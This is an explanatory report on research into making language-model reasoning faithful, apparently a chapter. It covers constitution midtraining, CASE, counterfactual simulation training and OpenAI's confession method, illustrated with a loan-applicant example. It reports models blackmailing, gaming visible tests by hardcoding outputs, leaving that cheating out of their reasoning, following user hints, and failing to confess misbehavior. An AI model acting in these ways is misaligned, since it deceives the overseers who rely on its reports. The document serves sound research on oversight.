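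Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI character thinks through its choices. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behavior. The researchers are unsure whether the characters' reasoning matters, because any stories about a kind AI might work just as well.

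OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found less lasting effects from training on documents. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training taught the model to reason at length. More realistic tests showed no substantial difference between a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Differences in later training may explain the conflict with Anthropic's results, since Anthropic's later training targeted harmless behavior and could have reinforced what the documents taught.

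Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, also cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A lender that trained a model to reason well about car loans should therefore test it separately on mortgages.

### Making the decision follow the reasons

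A model can learn to give good reasons and still decide on other grounds. Somov and colleagues edited completed forms and showed that models often ignore the changes. They tried to train two models to take such changes into account.

They used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each prompt contained a form that the researchers had edited. The preferred response gave the decision that the edited form implied, and the rejected one stuck to the original decision. The table shows how often, in percent, the decision matched the form both before and after an edit:

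| Task | Qwen-3 8B untrained | Trained | Llama-3.1 8B untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 52 | 73 | 27 | 29 |
| Checking claims against evidence | 31 | 29 | 26 | 29 |
| Checking statements against a table | 19 | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Predicting a program's output | 30 | 37 | 22 | 34 |

Only two of the eight gains exceed 10 points, though Somov and colleagues call the gains substantial. Even in Qwen's 21-point gain in grading, little came from following edits better. The share of its grades that matched the rubric before any edit rose from 63 to 86 percent. Without the training, 83 percent of those matches held after an edit, compared with 85 percent with it. Llama improved more by this measure, from 77 to 94 percent in grading and from 69 to 83 percent on programs.

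Accuracy often rose much more. Qwen judged 92 percent of the claims correctly after training, up from 63 percent, but it followed edits no more often, so it had improved at the task without coming to rely on the checklist.

The results cover only these four tasks, so they don't show whether a model would behave the same way on a loan form. The training rewards a model for following both corrections and mistaken edits.

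Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combined training with a change to how the model produces its answer. They fine-tuned models on ordinary questions with reasoning and answers, and on three altered versions:

- The question stays the same, but the reasoning leads to a different answer, which the model must give.
- The question contains a misleading hint, but the reasoning and answer stay the same.
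- The question is missing, and the model must answer from the reasoning alone.

In the altered versions, the model learns only from the answer, so it doesn't learn to write bad reasoning. When the trained model is used, the software blocks it from using the question while it writes the answer. It can still use its reasoning and, in multiple-choice tests, the answer options. The lender could do the same by letting the model read Velez's application while it writes the reasons, then hiding the application before it decides.

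Wang and colleagues combined four tests into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer depends entirely on the reasoning. Across three models and four sets of questions, their method scored an average of 37 percent higher than the best competing method in each case, with about the same accuracy. But most of the gain came from blocking the question, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions show:

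| Method | Combined score | Answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning (%) | Answer changed when the question changed but the reasoning didn't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.165 | 4 | 36 |
| Training only | 0.217 | 8 | 23 |
| Blocking only | 0.627 | 61 | 2 |
| Both | 0.646 | 64 | 0.2 |

Training alone made the answers depend less on the question. But blocking the model's view of the question almost guarantees a good result on the dots test, because a model that can't see the question and has only dots for reasoning has to guess. With blocking, the answer does have to come through the reasoning, but that dependence is mostly due to the software, much as it was when Somov and colleagues had a program calculate the decision.

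The method also did well on new kinds of questions, but this result doesn't suggest that the training itself transferred. After training on yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge, Llama scored 0.614 on the easy science questions, compared with 0.165 for the original model. However, the software was still blocking the question, and the original model scored 0.627 with blocking alone.

Information from the question can also get around the blocking, because the model computes its internal representation of each reasoning word while it can still see the question, and the answer can draw on these representations. Velez's clumsy English could therefore influence the decision through them without appearing in the reasons themselves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried deleting the question before the answer, which would prevent the problem, but this gave lower accuracy and worse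 scores on their tests.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, took a different approach. They didn't try to stop a model from following improper hints. They trained it to write reasoning from which a reader could tell that a hint had changed the answer. The method has five steps:

1. Take a question with two possible answers and add a hint, such as the user's opinion.
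2. Have the model answer with and without the hint.
3. Show a second model the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer, and ask it to predict the answer without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts, until the second model predicts correctly.
5. Train the original model to prefer reasoning that led to correct predictions, and repeat the process for up to six rounds.

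In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut that her husband had been saving, and the user adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no and explained that eating a donut was a minor matter. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that it would normally answer yes and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

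The score for this training is the geometric mean of two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model can't score well by attributing every answer to a hint, because the second rate would fall. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 12 percent of the influenced answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent.

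Training also worked much better than prompting. Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B to reason exhaustively, gave it a definition of faithful reasoning, and described the test to it. The trained version scored 25 points higher than the model did with the best of these prompts.

Some of the improvement carried over to new situations. On hints absent from training, the score reached 81 percent. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets, including medical questions. But training hardly helped with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53 to 57 percent on these hints, and from 34 to 72 percent on hints in favor of an answer. A lender's model might learn to disclose a manager's note that recommended refusal, but not one that warned against granting the loan.

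Hase and Potts also tried the method on changes other than hints, such as asking for the least likely option when the original question asked for the most likely. Predictions improved by only about two points, and on some question sets the improvement came from more consistent answers, not more informative reasoning. Training on one type of change didn't transfer to the other.

By design, the training mostly leaves the model's decisions unchanged. A reader who saw only the answers could predict the model's behavior about as well after training as before, and accuracy usually changed by one or two points. A trained model might still refuse Velez because of a manager's note, but its explanation would mention the note, and an officer could reverse the decision.

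Jia and colleagues reached a similar result without rewarding the reasoning. They used ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, but changed which parts of the text the model could learn from. In their most reliable version, only the reasoning directly shaped the training updates, so the model had less opportunity to learn shortcuts from the question to the answer.

In one experiment, small models were rewarded when their repairs to faulty computer programs passed a set of visible tests. They soon learned to cheat by writing a list of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of a hidden set. After ordinary training, the models hardly ever mentioned the cheating in their reasoning. After the modified training, they still cheated but often mentioned it.

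Researchers gave another model the modified training on math problems without hints, then tested it on new problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training. When it did, its reasoning contained the hinted value about 90 percent of the time, while that rate fell during ordinary training. This is a loose standard, since reasoning that ends with the hinted answer will usually include it. The rate of explicitly acknowledging the hint also fell during ordinary training but held steady during the modified training, which is better evidence that the difference is real.

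### Confessions after the answer

In December 2025 OpenAI described a method that trains a model to write a separate "confession" about its answer. After answering, the model is asked for a report in a set format that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, including implied ones, states whether it complied with each, and mentions any doubts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the model's reward.

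OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehavior, such as chances to cheat on a task. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it may make the model's confessions look more reliable than they are. If the model misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, it would have hidden or missed more than a fifth of its misconduct.

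According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion rather than deceit, since a model can't confess to an error it doesn't recognize. The training made confessions only modestly more honest.

A confession is a post-hoc report by design, and a lender could use it to decide which forms an officer should check. It would work best for a breach the model can detect, such as citing a missed payment that isn't in Velez's file. It would work less well if her clumsy English influenced the decision, because the model may be unable to detect that influence, just as shoppers denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings.

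### Can a lender set the form of hidden reasoning?

A lender might try to avoid these problems by having the model follow the form in its hidden reasoning, before it decides. Current models don't seem to follow such instructions well. Hase and Potts could not use their prompts about faithful reasoning on gpt-oss-120b because instructions generally didn't change its reasoning style. They could only vary how much it reasoned, and more reasoning didn't reliably make the influence of hints easier to detect. Jia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and others with a broader version of this finding as its title, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*.

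A model that can't make its reasoning follow a checklist on request may also have difficulty keeping mention of an improper influence out of the reasoning text when asked, which would help anyone checking its decisions. But a lender who tells a model to consider income, then debts, then payment history can't assume that the hidden reasoning will follow that order.

Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Velez's application is far simpler than the problems in those tests, so such a model might decide it without writing anything down.
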